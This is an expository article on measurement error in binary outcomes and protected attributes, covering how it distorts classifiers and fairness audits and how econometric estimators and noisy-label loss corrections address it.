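# Measurement Error in Outcomes and Protected Attributes in Classification: Econometric and Loss-Function Corrections

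## How outcomes, covariates and group membership get recorded wrongly

Measurement error is the difference between a variable's recorded value and its true value. Statisticians have studied it since the 1870s, mostly in regression, where the aim is to estimate how strongly one quantity depends on another. It also matters in classification. Banks and courts use classifiers, which are rules fitted to past records, to label people as likely or unlikely to repay a loan or return for trial. Regulators and researchers then use similar records to check whether the decisions treat racial groups, or men and women, alike. Errors in these records can therefore distort both the classifier and the audit.

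In the standard linear model, random error in an explanatory variable biases the estimate, while random error in the outcome only makes it less precise. The algebra behind this econometric rule of thumb fails for yes-or-no variables, and outcomes and group membership in a loan or court file are usually yes-or-no. The rule is therefore not a sound reason to worry more about errors in covariates and group membership than about errors in outcomes. Few analysts check for measurement error, at least in medicine. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies, in which 44% mentioned measurement error and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it.

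### A lender's file

Suppose a lender is deciding on personal loans. Each applicant has a true outcome Y, equal to 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The applicant also has covariates X, such as income and existing debts, which machine-learning researchers call features, and a protected attribute A, here membership of one of two racial groups, coded 1 and 0. The lender records these as Y′, X′ and A′. Y′ may differ from Y because a clerk credited a payment to the wrong account, X′ may differ from X because the applicant rounded an income up, and A′ may differ from A because someone guessed the applicant's race from a surname.

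The lender uses past loans to estimate P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that an applicant with covariates x will repay. It approves everyone whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold t. Ŷ = 1 denotes an approval and Ŷ = 0 a refusal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the same letters, with loan default as an example of an outcome, and assumes that the data contain the true Y and A.

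An auditor can compare the two groups by their approval rates alone. The demographic parity gap is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, the demand that this gap be zero, on two grounds. A lender could meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, even a perfect classifier, one with Ŷ = Y for everybody, fails the test. They propose equalized odds instead:

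P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the same share of people who would repay gets a loan in each group. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the same share of people who would default gets a loan in each group. A perfect classifier always meets both requirements.

The two measures need different data. A lender knows its own decisions, so a demographic parity audit can go wrong only through A′. An equalized odds audit can go wrong through A′ or Y′. Errors in Y′ still affect demographic parity indirectly, because a lender that trains on wrong outcomes builds a different classifier and approves different people. (A lender also never observes repayment by applicants it turned down. That is a problem of missing data and needs separate treatment.)

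### Where the errors come from

The best-known errors in recorded outcomes come from criminal justice. Studies that validate tools for predicting reoffending often use re-arrest or a new conviction as the record of who reoffended. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the evidence on algorithms in judicial decisions, points out that many crimes go unreported, so even complete police and court files would miss them. The shortfall also varies by place and over time with the resources of law enforcement. The paper treats studies of failure to appear in court as more reliable, because that outcome is easier to record accurately and depends less on policing.

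Some records are even further from the event of interest because they are only forecasts of it. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), a paper on software for regressions with misclassified binary variables, uses data on people admitted to pretrial custody in Prince William County, Virginia, between 2016 and 2019. The outcome is "pretrial failure", which means missing the trial date or reoffending before it. In its place, the data record a risk algorithm's recommendation to detain or release and the judge's decision. The paper's hypothesis is that both may err at rates that depend on the defendant's race.

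Income is a natural example of a mismeasured covariate. Bound, Brown and colleagues compared survey reports of earnings with Social Security records for the same people. The reports were fairly accurate, but high earners tended to understate their earnings relative to low earners. Retrospective reports of unemployment were much less accurate, and people left out even long spells.

Group membership is often missing from the data. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) notes that US law bars lenders from using race directly in decisions on non-mortgage loans. Analysts who need the missing attribute must predict it from other data. They commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and place of residence. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) treats the resulting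 labels as error-prone measurements of true race and summarizes the errors in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often people of each true race receive each label.

These errors can be large. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) matched North Carolina voter files, which record race, to the median household income of each voter's area. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. The error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points with each additional $10,000 of neighborhood income. A large language model given the same task showed no such gradient for Black voters. BISG's gradient is a problem for lending audits because income also predicts repayment.

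### Classical, Berkson and differential error

Most econometric results start by assuming classical error, where the recorded value equals the truth plus noise, X′ = X + U, and U has mean zero and is independent of the true value and of everything else in the model. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, in *Measurement error in survey data*, include in "everything else" the true values of the other variables and the errors in measuring them. A blood pressure reading that varies randomly around the patient's true pressure roughly fits this assumption. The earnings reports that Bound and colleagues checked against Social Security records violate it, because their errors depend on true earnings.

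In Berkson error, the true value instead scatters around the recorded one, X = X′ + U, with U independent of X′. It arises when an analyst assigns individuals a group-level value, as *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* explains for studies of occupational exposure. A lender that fills in missing incomes with the average for the applicant's postcode creates roughly this kind of error.

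Error is also either non-differential, meaning that its rate, given the true value, does not vary with the other variables in the analysis, or differential, meaning that it does. In the lending file, errors in Y′ are non-differential if a true repayer has the same chance of a wrong record whatever their income or race. Errors in A′ are non-differential if a member of group 0 has the same chance of a wrong label whether or not they repay. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) describes a differential case from medicine. Researchers studying cervical cancer tested for exposure to a herpes virus with both a refined blood test and a less accurate one, and the less accurate test was wrong less often for women who had the cancer than for women who did not.

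Error can be differential even when someone recorded the variable before the outcome happened. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that such error must be non-differential among five myths about measurement error. In their counterexample, people with a strong family history of disease remember it better and are also more likely to fall ill later. They also warn that cutting a continuous variable into categories can turn non-differential error into differential error, which matters to any lender that sorts incomes into bands.

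### Random error in a regression line

Suppose for the moment that the outcome is continuous, say the number of dollars an applicant eventually repays, and that it depends on income in a straight line. With the means subtracted,

Y = βX + ε,

where ε is everything about repayment that income does not explain. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of income and repayment divided by the variance of income.

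When the outcome is recorded with classical error, we observe Y′ = Y + V. Because V is unrelated to X, X has the same covariance with Y′ as with Y, and the estimated slope still centers on β. Only the residual variance grows, from var(ε) to var(ε) + var(V). If V has the same variance as ε, the standard error of the slope rises by 41%, and doubling the sample size restores the lost precision.

Now put the error in income instead, X′ = X + U. The covariance of X′ with Y is still β·var(X), because U is unrelated to Y. But the estimator now divides by the variance of X′, which includes the noise. In a large sample the slope settles at

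β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)).

If true income has a standard deviation of $20,000 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $10,000, the estimated effect of income is the true effect multiplied by 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8. A lender will then estimate that each extra $1,000 of income brings $40 more in repayment when the true figure is $50. If the error's standard deviation were also $20,000, the lender would estimate $25. This bias is called attenuation, and van Smeden and colleagues stress that a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value.

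In *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, Hausman (2001) calls attenuation the "Iron Law of Econometrics" and cites a survey of research on the wage return to schooling, where the downward bias is often 25% to 33%. If the error in measured schooling were classical, its variance would be a third to a half of the variance of true schooling. Hausman notes that adding classical error in the outcome does not change the bias but reduces precision further.

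Berkson error in income does not attenuate the slope. Substituting X = X′ + U into Y = βX + ε gives Y = βX′ + (βU + ε), and since U is unrelated to X′, the slope remains β. The error adds to the residual, much as outcome error does. So even in the linear model, the effect of an error depends on how it arose as well as on which variable it affects.

The iron law also has limits. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that differential error can bias an estimate in either direction, and so can non-differential error in a variable with more than two categories. An audit that compares five racial groups may therefore understate some gaps and overstate others, even when errors in the race labels are unrelated to the outcome.

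### Why yes-or-no variables are different

When the true outcome Y is binary, the error U = Y′ − Y can only be 0 or −1 if Y is 1, and 0 or 1 if Y is 0. The error therefore cannot be independent of Y, so it cannot be classical. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) makes the same point about a binary treatment.

The process has two error rates, the chance a0 that a true 0 is recorded as 1 and the chance a1 that a true 1 is recorded as 0. The average error is a0 among true 0s and −a1 among true 1s, so error and truth are negatively correlated whenever either rate is above zero. The overall average error is usually not zero either. Suppose that 40% of released defendants reoffend, that police catch 70% of those and that nobody is arrested by mistake, so a0 = 0 and a1 = 0.3. The recorded rate is then 28%. In a sample of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval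 would run from about 27% to 29%, far below the true 40%. *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) warned of this problem and judged errors in binary data probably more serious than errors in continuous data.

The effect on a classifier follows from counting the two ways in which a person with covariates x can end up with a recorded 1. Either the person is a true 1 and the record is right, or the person is a true 0 and the record is wrong:

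P(Y′ = 1 | x) = (1 − a1)·P(Y = 1 | x) + a0·(1 − P(Y = 1 | x)).

Collecting terms gives the basic misclassification equation:

P(Y′ = 1 | x) = a0 + J·P(Y = 1 | x), where J = 1 − a0 − a1.

J is the Youden index, the share of the true signal that survives misclassification. The derivation assumes non-differential error, meaning that a0 and a1 are the same at every x. Hausman writes the equation for probit and logit models, the standard regressions for binary outcomes, and adds the condition a0 + a1 < 1, which keeps J positive. If the sum were exactly 1, recorded outcomes would be unrelated to true ones, and if it were greater than 1, they would be negatively correlated with them.

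The recorded probability lies between a0 and 1 − a1, and every difference in probability between two applicants shrinks by the factor J. A linear regression of Y′ on x therefore returns J times the slope for Y, so the textbook rule that error biases the slope when it is in a covariate but not when it is in the outcome does not hold here. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* states the general result that error in a binary outcome biases both linear and non-linear models, even when every covariate is correct.

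Logit models are more sensitive to these errors because they use log odds, which stretch out probabilities near 0 and 1. With error rates of 2% each way, an applicant with a true repayment probability of 99% appears to have 97%, and one with 1% appears to have 3%. The distance between their log odds shrinks by about 24%, even though J is 0.96. This helps explain why, in simulations reported by Hausman, misclassifying as little as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias even in large samples.

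A lender may care more about decisions than coefficients. Since J is positive, applicants with higher true probabilities also have higher recorded ones, so their ranking doesn't change, but the effective approval threshold does. With a0 = a1 = 0.1, a lender that approves applicants with a recorded probability above 80% is requiring a true probability above 87.5%, so it rejects applicants whose true probability is between 80% and 87.5%. Correcting the threshold requires a0 and a1, and estimating them is a separate problem.

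### Two groups with a 20-point gap

We can compare errors in outcomes with errors in group membership using two hypothetical groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group 1, 600 people would repay, and in group 0, 400 would. The true repayment rates (Y = 1) are therefore 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

If 10% of outcomes are flipped at random, group 1 loses 60 of its 600 recorded repayers and gains 40 from its 400 defaulters, which leaves 580. Group 0 loses 40 of its 400 repayers and gains 60 from its 600 defaulters, which leaves 420. The recorded repayment rates are 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. The misclassification equation gives the same answer, since J = 0.8 and 0.8 × 20 = 16.

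If instead the outcomes are recorded correctly but 10% of group labels are flipped at random, 100 people move from group 1 to group 0 in the records, including 60 repayers, and 100 move the other way, including 40 repayers. Group 1 again has 580 recorded repayers and group 0 has 420. The gap is again 16 points, so someone who saw only the recorded rates could not tell which column contained the errors.

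The general formula for group labels resembles the one for outcomes. A group's contamination rate is the share of people recorded in it who truly belong to the other group, written c1 for group 1 and c0 for group 0. If mislabeled people repay at the usual rate for their true group, the recorded gap is (1 − c1 − c0) times the true gap. Here both contamination rates are 10% because the groups are the same size. With unequal groups, the two kinds of error would no longer have the same effect on the gap. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives the corresponding result for analysts who assign each person a single race. Within each area, the bias is proportional to the total misclassification rate and opposite in sign to the true disparity. This result assumes that names don't help predict the outcome once race and location are known.

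Equal recorded gaps do not mean equal effects on a fairness audit. Suppose the lender has a perfect classifier and approves exactly the people who would repay. An auditor checks it against the flawed records:

| Error in the records | Recorded repayment rates | Gap in repayment | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
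| 10% of outcomes | 58% and 42% | 16 points | 20 points | 7.4 points |
| 10% of group labels | 58% and 42% | 16 points | 16 points | 0 |
| Both, independently | 56.4% and 43.6% | 12.8 points | 16 points | 5.9 points |

Outcome errors do not affect the demographic parity gap, which is computed without Y′, but they make the classifier appear to violate equalized odds when it does not. Of the 580 recorded repayers in group 1, 540 (93.1%) are real and got loans, compared with 360 of the 420 (85.7%) in group 0. The false positive rates also differ by 7.4 points. Outcomes are misrecorded at the same rates in both groups, but false repayers make up a larger share of recorded repayers in group 0, where true repayers are scarcer. Group-label errors hide a fifth of the demographic parity gap but create no violation of equalized odds, because this classifier treats all repayers alike whatever their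 label.

All these figures assume that errors are random within each group. The North Carolina voter data suggest that labeling errors often are not, since BISG mislabeled Black voters more often in richer areas. If 80 of the 100 people in group 0 who are mislabeled as group 1 are repayers, instead of 40, and the rest of the label example stays the same, group 1 shows 620 repayers and group 0 shows 380. The recorded gap in repayment is then 24 points, larger than the true gap, even though the number of wrong labels is unchanged.

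## Econometric corrections for misclassified outcomes

A lender that knows a0 and a1 can solve the misclassification equation for the true probability:

P(Y = 1 | x) = (P(Y′ = 1 | x) − a0) / J.

With a0 = a1 = 0.1, a recorded repayment probability of 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80%. Machine-learning researchers similarly use known error rates to correct the loss that a classifier minimizes in training. But lenders and courts rarely know these rates. Econometricians have mostly tried to estimate them from the flawed records alone. *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) introduced the standard method. It works well if its assumptions hold, but otherwise its estimates can be worse than uncorrected ones.

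### What goes wrong in an ordinary probit

Probit and logit models assume that an applicant repays if x′b + e is above zero. The index x′b is the sum of the applicant's covariates x, weighted by b, and e stands for everything else that affects repayment. The true repayment probability is F(x′b) if e is distributed symmetrically around zero with cumulative distribution function F. F is normal in a probit and logistic in a logit. In both models, the probability is close to 0 when the index is very low and close to 1 when it is very high.

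A share a0 of recorded outcomes are 1 even when the index is very low, and a share a1 are 0 even when it is very high. An ordinary probit cannot fit these plateaus. At an index of −4, it gives a recorded 1 a probability of 0.003%, the logarithm of which is −10.4, compared with −0.7 for a recorded 1 at an index of zero. Maximum likelihood chooses the b that maximizes the sum of these logarithms, so a few wrong records at the extremes pull b strongly towards zero and flatten the whole fitted curve.

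In a thesis on job mobility in Ireland, Bergin (2011) simulated samples of 10,000 people and flipped 10% of their outcomes at random. The table lists people in order of their index, lowest first, and compares the true and recorded shares of 1s with the predictions of an ordinary probit fitted to the flipped data.

| Position in the sample | True share of 1s | Recorded share of 1s | Ordinary probit's prediction |
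|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 100 | 0% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1.9% | 11.5% | 23.9% |
| 5,001 to 6,000 | 89.3% | 81.5% | 67.6% |
| 9,901 to 9,990 | 100% | 89.8% | 99.8% |

In the second row, the probit predicts 24% where the true share is 2%. This 22-point error is more than twice the 10% of records that Bergin flipped. A lender using this model would badly misjudge applicants who are fairly safe or fairly risky.

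### Estimating the error rates and coefficients together

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton replace F(x′b) in the likelihood with the probability of a recorded 1, which is a0 + J·F(x′b). For n people the log-likelihood becomes

Σ { Y′ᵢ · ln[a0 + J·F(xᵢ′b)] + (1 − Y′ᵢ) · ln[1 − a0 − J·F(xᵢ′b)] }.

The analyst chooses a0, a1 and b to maximize this sum. If both error rates are zero, J is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary probit or logit. If a0 is 0.1, a recorded 1 at an index of −4 has a probability of about 10%. Its logarithm is −2.3, instead of −10.4 in the ordinary probit, so it no longer pulls b towards zero. Hausman points out that the analyst can also use the estimates of a0 and a1 to test for misclassification, and can fit the same equation by nonlinear least squares.

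The misclassification rates a0 and a1 can be estimated without verified outcomes by using people whose covariates leave little doubt about their true outcome. Almost nobody with a very low index truly repays, so the share of these applicants recorded as repaying is close to a0. Almost everyone with a very high index truly repays, so the share recorded as defaulting is close to a1. The rise in the recorded repayment rate between these two extremes then determines b.

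This argument needs F to be curved. In a linear probability model, where P(Y = 1 | x) = b₀ + b₁x, the recorded probability is

(a0 + J·b₀) + J·b₁·x.

This is also a straight line, so the data identify only its intercept and slope, which depend on four unknowns. If recorded repayment rises by 4 percentage points with each extra $1,000 of income, the true slope could be 4 points (J = 1), 5 points (J = 0.8) or 8 points (J = 0.5).

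Bergin gives an example with 20 workers. Eight of the ten with some characteristic change jobs, as do four of the ten without it, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the records are wrong for half of the eight who stay and a quarter of the twelve who move, J is 0.25 and the recorded rates are 70% and 60%. Those two recorded rates are not enough to determine the two true rates and the two error rates. A probit would not help, because with a single yes-or-no covariate there are only two probabilities to fit, and some intercept and slope will fit any pair.

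The method also requires a0 + a1 to be below one. Because F is symmetric, F(−x′b) = 1 − F(x′b), so the parameters (a0, a1, b) give the same recorded probabilities as (1 − a1, 1 − a0, −b). For example, error rates of 10% with a positive effect of income fit the data as well as error rates of 90% with a negative effect. The restriction rules out the second solution. In one set of Bergin's simulations, which did not impose this restriction, the estimated error rates averaged 90.4% and 90.0% when both true rates were 10%. When the search started from the true coefficients, the averages were 9.6% and 10.0%.

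### How well it works

The estimator performs well in favorable conditions. With 10,000 people, a strong covariate and true error rates of 20% in each direction, Bergin's estimates averaged 19.9% and 19.8% over 1,000 simulations.

The method is much less reliable when few people have an extreme index. When Bergin cut the covariate's effect to a third and set both error rates at 10%, the estimates of a0 ranged from 7% to 12%, but those of a1 ranged from −7% to 19%. In this design, about 1,600 of the 10,000 people have a true probability below 2.3% and only about 14 have one above 97.7%, so the estimate of a1 depends on very few people and on the assumed shape of the curve. Small samples can also keep the search from converging. With the strong covariate but only 1,000 people and 1% error, it converged in only 542 of 1,000 attempts.

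Negative estimates can arise by chance, if nobody at one extreme happens to have a wrong record, but Bergin notes that in real data they may also mean the error rates depend on the covariates.

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton applied the method to job changes reported in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. According to Hausman, the corrected probit estimates were 6% for a0, the chance that someone who stayed is recorded as changing jobs, and 31% for a1, the chance that a real change is missed. Many coefficients changed by large amounts. With these rates J is 0.63, so differences in recorded probabilities are 63% of the true differences. Even a 6% false-positive rate produces many false job changes because most people stay in their jobs. If 10% of workers truly moved, 6.9% of the sample would be correctly recorded as movers and 5.4% would be stayers recorded as movers,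 so 44% of the recorded job changes would be false.

Researchers have since used the estimator on smoking, cheating by students, tax evasion and insurance fraud, where people have reasons to misreport. Corrections can also change a study's conclusions. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* (2009) revisits Hyslop's study of women's employment. Allowing for a fairly small amount of error in recorded employment overturned that study's conclusions and led to overwhelming rejection of the hypothesis that fertility is exogenous, meaning unrelated to unobserved influences on women's work.

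### Dropping the normal curve

These estimates depend on the choice of F, so Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton also proposed a two-step semiparametric estimator, which keeps the index x′b but does not specify F.

The first uses Han's maximum rank correlation. The analyst compares every pair of people in which one has a recorded 1 and the other a recorded 0, and chooses the b that most often gives the higher index to the person with the 1. This works because a positive J preserves the ranking of probabilities. The method recovers the relative sizes of the coefficients but not their scale.

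The second step is isotonic regression, which fits the share of recorded 1s as a curve that never falls as the index increases. The curve's lowest level estimates a0 and its highest estimates 1 − a1.

In an early draft, Hausman reports semiparametric error rates of 4% and 40% for the job-change data and describes them as quite similar to the probit's 6% and 31%. Most coefficients differed little between the two methods. But the estimates for missed job changes, 40% and 31%, are nine percentage points apart, even though Hausman calls all four error rates very precisely estimated. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more here than sampling error, which is a reason to distrust the small standard errors.

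Even the semiparametric estimator requires the assumption that the true probability reaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. Suppose recorded repayment levels off at 10% among a lender's worst applicants and at 90% among its best. Under the misclassification model, both plateaus come from recording errors. But the same data would arise if the records were perfect and the true probability ran from 10% to 90%, for example because one in ten of the worst applicants repays with a relative's help and one in ten of the best defaults after losing a job. Without the assumption, no sample is large enough to distinguish the two explanations.

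The problem is subtler within parametric models, because probit and logit probabilities are similar in the middle and differ in the tails. At an index of −3, the probit's probability is 0.13%, while a logit scaled to match it in the middle gives about 0.6%. If the logit is correct, the misclassification rates estimated with a corrected probit may include some of that difference. I expect this problem to be worst when the true error rates are small.

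### Error rates that vary between people

The basic model also assumes that a0 and a1 are the same for everyone. In *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates*, Meyer, Mittag and Goerge linked three household surveys to administrative records and found that 23% to 50% of households receiving food stamps did not report it. With errors that large, it matters a great deal if some kinds of household underreport more than others.

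*Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* used linked food stamp records to test several corrections against the truth. When the errors depended on covariates, estimators that assumed independence made the bias worse in every case examined. These estimators were also sensitive to functional form. Estimators that let misreporting vary with covariates did well when they used validation data or an accurate model of the misreporting. Adding outside information, even just the aggregate rate of underreporting, tended to make corrections more robust.

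This is the most serious evidence against using the Hausman estimator by default. An analyst who suspects that outcomes are misclassified usually also has reason to suspect that this happens more often for some people than for others. In a fairness audit, the obvious case is error rates that differ between racial groups.

The R package COMBO allows for this kind of variation. As *COMBO and COMMA* explains, it fits one logit for the true outcome and two for the record, one among true 1s and one among true 0s, each with its own covariates. It estimates them with an expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate each person's probability of being a true 1. For an applicant with a 20% repayment probability, a recorded repayment and error rates of 10%, this is

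(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

The second step refits the three logits using these probabilities in place of the unknown true outcomes. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Maximizing the likelihood directly is also possible but tends to be unstable in large datasets and sensitive to starting values. COMBO also offers a Bayesian version.

The mirror-image solution also arises here, where it is called label switching. The likelihood is the same if the two true categories swap names, so the algorithm may report the coefficients for default as those for repayment. COMBO compares the two labelings and keeps the one with the larger Youden index. This is sensible when records are better than chance, but if they were worse, the procedure would pick the wrong labeling and reverse the sign of every coefficient. The package also assumes that all covariates are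 free of error, which may not hold for a lender that uses self-reported incomes.

Misreporting may also depend on unobserved traits. People who are ashamed of receiving benefits may be less likely to claim them and, if they do, less likely to admit it. In simulations in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (Denteh and Nguimkeu, 2025), such errors caused severe problems for most conventional methods, including Hausman's.

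Denteh and Nguimkeu's remedy is to verify one of the two answers. A survey in Ghana asked people who said they had national health insurance to show their card. If the cards are reliable, recoding everyone who could not show one as uninsured removes the false positives, and the only remaining errors are insured people who said they were uninsured. A person is then recorded as insured only if they are insured and report it correctly, and Denteh and Nguimkeu model these two outcomes jointly. In the Ghanaian data, education, religion and ethnicity were positively associated with enrollment in the ordinary estimates but negatively associated with it in the corrected ones.

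Checking the cards was not enough, because putting the recoded answers into an ordinary probit does not reduce the bias and can in theory reverse the sign of an effect. A lender that audits only its recorded defaults would have the same problem with the defaults it failed to record.

### A variable that settles the truth at its extremes

Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, do without both F and constant error rates. They need a continuous variable V, called a special regressor, with two properties. Given the true outcome and the other covariates, V must not affect the chance of a wrong record. And at its lowest and highest values, V must make the true outcome virtually certain. The first property gives

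P(Y′ = 1 | x, v) = a0(x) + J(x)·P(Y = 1 | x, v),

where the error rates may vary with x in any way but not with v. At the value of V where a true 1 is impossible, the recorded share of 1s equals a0(x). Where a true 1 is certain, the recorded share of 0s equals a1(x). This is the plateau argument again, but the analyst now has to defend a claim about one named variable instead of a curve. Lewbel proposed an earlier special-regressor estimator in 2000 and warned that it was unlikely to be practical, since it required third-order derivatives. Kanaya and Taylor need only one nonparametric regression.

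They apply it to miscarriages of justice in Virginia's General District Courts, where judges decide cases without juries. The true outcome is whether the defendant was guilty, and the recorded outcome is whether the judge convicted. The sample contains 652,746 trials for traffic offenses and violent misdemeanors. All the defendants had an earlier arrest or conviction, and 72% of the trials ended in conviction. The special regressor is the average criminal fines per year that the defendant incurred after the trial. They assume that a defendant who later incurs very large fines was almost certainly guilty in the trial being studied.

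Kanaya and Taylor check whether the conviction rate levels off as V approaches each end of its range. It levels off at high future fines, as it should if everyone there is guilty. It does not level off at zero fines, which makes sense because many guilty people are never caught again. Wrongful acquittals can therefore be estimated from the upper end, but wrongful convictions can't be estimated from the lower end.

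The estimated chance that a guilty defendant goes free is about 18% for traffic offenses, regardless of race and sex, and between 32% and 42% for violent offenses. These figures are upper bounds if some defendants with very high future fines were innocent. If judges are more likely to convict people who will offend again, even after accounting for guilt or innocence in the current case, the figures apply only to defendants with very high future fines, and guilty defendants with lower future fines go free at least as often. Kanaya and Taylor call the figures upper bounds in this case too, but their condition implies that they are lower bounds.

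For wrongful convictions the paper adds an assumption about the unobserved influences on guilt: that their most common value is also their median. The conviction rate then rises fastest at the point where defendants are equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Writing P* for the conviction rate at that point, P* = (1 + a0 − a1)/2, and so

a0 = 2P* + a1 − 1.

The resulting estimates range from 42% for white men charged with violent offenses to 70% for black men charged with traffic offenses. Kanaya and Taylor advise against putting much weight on them, and the estimates are hard to believe. For black men in traffic cases, they imply that judges convict 82% of the guilty and 70% of the innocent, so a trial would hardly distinguish between the two. The sample leaves out dismissals and guilty pleas, which might explain this, but I think a failed assumption is at least as likely an explanation.

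The wrongful acquittal figures are more credible, but they too assume that future fines are unrelated to the judge's mistakes. That assumption might fail because a conviction could itself change later behavior. Kanaya and Taylor tested this in one county that assigns cases to judges at random, using differences in judges' conviction rates. They estimated that conviction lowered future fines by 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.29, so the test can't rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

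Kanaya and Taylor suggest the same approach for credit approvals, hiring and university admissions, with later repayment, earnings or grades as the special regressor. A lender would have to find people whose later repayments leave no doubt about whether they were creditworthy when they applied.

### Bounds when the rates are only limited

If no assumption determines the error rates exactly, an analyst may still be able to bound them. Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived bounds on the true distribution from a cap on the share of corrupted records. If at most 10% of outcomes are wrong, in any pattern, a recorded repayment rate of 58% means that the true rate lies between 48% and 68%. Molinari (2008) instead restricts the misclassification probabilities themselves and finds every true distribution compatible with those restrictions and the data. Both approaches are forms of partial identification.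 A larger sample makes the estimated ends of the range more precise but does not bring them together.

Separate caps on a0 and a1 give a narrower range here. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, derive bounds that, without further information, reduce to

(p − A0)/(1 − A0) ≤ P(Y = 1 | x) ≤ p/(1 − A1),

where p is the recorded probability and A0 and A1 are the largest values that a0 and a1 could take. The lower end assumes as many false 1s as possible and no false 0s, and the upper end assumes the reverse. With both caps at 10% and p = 58%, the true rate lies between 53.3% and 64.4%.

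A variable that shifts the true outcome without affecting the errors can provide the caps on a0 and a1. Mondal and Wang suggest randomly assigned eligibility for a job training program, which affects participation but should not affect how honestly people report it. As long as a0 + a1 is at most one, a0 cannot exceed the lowest recorded probability at any value of this variable, and a1 cannot exceed one minus the highest. If recorded participation ranges from 20% to 90%, then a0 is at most 20% and a1 at most 10%. The variable does not have to make the true outcome certain, as a special regressor must, but the bounds are wider when the recorded probabilities span a narrower range.

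Mondal and Wang compared their method with the Hausman estimator in simulations where the error rates varied with a covariate. For one coefficient, the Hausman estimator's root mean squared error stayed near 0.6 as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000, while the errors for the two ends of their method's estimated range fell from about 0.52 to 0.38. For the other coefficient, with normally distributed disturbances, the Hausman estimator was more accurate at 2,000 observations, with an error of 0.24 compared with 0.33 and 0.36 for the two ends of the range. A wrong assumption about the error rates can cause a large error in one coefficient that persists as the sample grows, yet have little effect on another, and an analyst with real data won't know which coefficients are badly affected.

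An auditor can bound the true gap much more tightly if the two groups share the same error rates. The recorded repayment rates in the earlier example are 58% and 42%, and we assume that neither error rate exceeds 10%. If both groups have the same a0 and a1, the true gap is 16 points divided by J, which is between 0.8 and 1, so the gap is between 16 and 20 points. If the error rates can differ between the groups, the gap can be anywhere from 6.7 to 28.9 points.

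## Changing the loss function to correct for noisy labels

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton built the error rates into the likelihood of a probit or logit. Boosted trees, neural networks and most other machine-learning classifiers learn by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as the prediction for a person moves away from the recorded outcome. Machine-learning researchers call errors in the recorded outcome "label noise" and correct for them by rewriting the loss. An analyst who knows the error rates a0 and a1 can do this for any type of classifier. But the corrected loss can make the predictions of very flexible classifiers worse, and in one common case the best decisions need no correction.

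### An unbiased loss

Let t be the score that a classifier gives an applicant, and L(t, y) the loss if the outcome is y. In logistic regression, the score is the log odds of repayment and the loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. An applicant with a predicted repayment probability of 90% adds 0.105 to the total loss if they repay and 2.303 if they default.

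A wrong record puts the wrong one of these numbers into the total. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a corrected loss L̃ for which such mistakes cancel out on average. For that, the average of L̃ over the possible records must equal L, first for a true repayer and then for a true defaulter:

(1 − a1)·L̃(t, 1) + a1·L̃(t, 0) = L(t, 1)

(1 − a0)·L̃(t, 0) + a0·L̃(t, 1) = L(t, 0).

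These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

L̃(t, 1) = [(1 − a0)·L(t, 1) − a1·L(t, 0)] / J

L̃(t, 0) = [(1 − a1)·L(t, 0) − a0·L(t, 1)] / J.

We can check the first equation by substituting the solution into its left side. The terms in L(t, 0) cancel, and L(t, 1) has the coefficient [(1 − a1)(1 − a0) − a1·a0]/J, which equals 1. We can check the second equation the same way.

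With a0 = 0.1 and a1 = 0.2, J is 0.7. For the applicant with a predicted probability of 90%, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 2.303)/0.7 = −0.52 for a recorded repayment and (0.8 × 2.303 − 0.1 × 0.105)/0.7 = 2.62 for a recorded default. If the applicant truly repays, the expected loss is 0.8 × (−0.52) + 0.2 × 2.62, or about 0.105, the same as with perfect records.

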